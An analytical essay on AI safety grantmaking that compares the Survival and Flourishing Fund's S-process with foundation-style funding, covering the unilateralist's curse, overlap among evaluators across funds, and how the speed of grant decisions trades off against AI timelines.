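If three Long-Term Future Fund managers each give a project a 4 and a fourth gives it −5, the average is 1.75 and the fund rejects the project. Under the S-process, any one of the first three could fund it.

That freedom is dangerous if a project could do harm. Suppose each of twelve judges has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, and their mistakes are independent. If any judge can fund the project alone, it has a 46 percent chance of getting money. If two particular judges have to agree, the chance is 0.25 percent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), by the same recommender who criticized SFF, cites avoiding it as a possible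 advantage of an ordinary foundation.

The same numbers can support the S-process. If an excellent project looks so strange that each judge has only a 5 percent chance of recognizing its value, it has a 46 percent chance of being funded if one supporter is enough, and almost no chance if two particular people must agree. Letting one enthusiast decide therefore makes sense for projects that would, at worst, waste money, such as a few months of unusual theory, but less so for projects that might speed up dangerous AI or provoke a political backlash.

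### How independent the judges are

These calculations assume that judges make different mistakes, but many of them know each other and work for several funders. Mowshowitz and Soares were SFF recommenders in 2025 and agreed to be evaluators for *Lightcone Commons*. Caleb Parikh also agreed to be an evaluator. He runs the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, each of which planned to contribute about $2 million to the first round. The funders also share donors. Tallinn is the main funder of SFF and offered half the money for Lightcone's first round. Moskovitz's fortune supports both Lightcone and Coefficient Giving, which by 2023 had provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money.

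An applicant's rejections from several of these funders may therefore reflect the judgment of only a few people. If those people share a mistaken idea of which research is useful, adding another fund with the same judges won't correct it.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* also predicts that evaluators who compete for a funder's trust will recommend what the funder wants to hear. Habryka responds that the S-process at least exposes disagreement. Staff at a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to their funder. Evaluators with different worldviews can instead criticize each other's recommendations in front of the funder. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger probably depends on how well the funder can judge the arguments.

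Many funders won't have much time to evaluate grants. Habryka suggests that someone who already has a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours, while choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about ten hours and choosing projects directly takes about 50. The platform saves donors a lot of work by letting them judge people instead of projects, but this also makes personal reputation more important. If evaluators also judge applicants by reputation, new applicants without connections are at a disadvantage.

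Trust in particular people also doesn't transfer easily. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations, according to the group's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The group doesn't extend that conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a narrower focus.

Grantmakers are harder to hold accountable for AI safety grants than for global health grants. GiveWell could learn from surveys that far fewer people used chlorine dispensers than it had believed, but no survey can count the catastrophes that Resolution prevents. Coefficient Giving's staff already forecast milestones such as hiring, though, and publishing how those forecasts turn out for AI safety grants would at least show how well the staff understand the organizations they fund.

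### What speed is worth

Coefficient Giving is deciding faster mainly because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much slower. Its applicants wait about five months from the deadline to a decision, and it says a whole round takes six to eight months.

The value lost by waiting depends on how long it will be before transformative AI arrives. Suppose a project does the same amount of good every month until then, and none afterward. If transformative AI is three years away, a five-month wait loses 14 percent of the project's value. If it is 20 years away, the wait loses only 2 percent. A review that took those five months and kept a funder from wasting 10 percent of its money would be worthwhile in the second case but not in the first.

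Shorter reviews also save staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its impact, so they can make sense even if transformative AI is far away. They are easiest to justify for small grants and for organizations the funder already knows. The $160 million for Resolution is as much as 16 grants the size of Tsimerman's, so even an extra month of review could be worthwhile if it had a reasonable chance of finding a serious problem.

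Funders can also act quickly without committing all the money at once. At SFF, a group of 30 to 40 people can approve payments, called speculation grants, before the main round. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. An applicant usually needs one of these grants before the recommenders in the main round will see the project.

Lightcone Commons plans a similar system. A person with a direct grant budget can give a project $10,000 immediately, and if the next round funds the project, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. People whose choices win wider support can therefore keep making grants. But the repayment shows only that other judges agreed with them, often before anyone knows whether the project worked.
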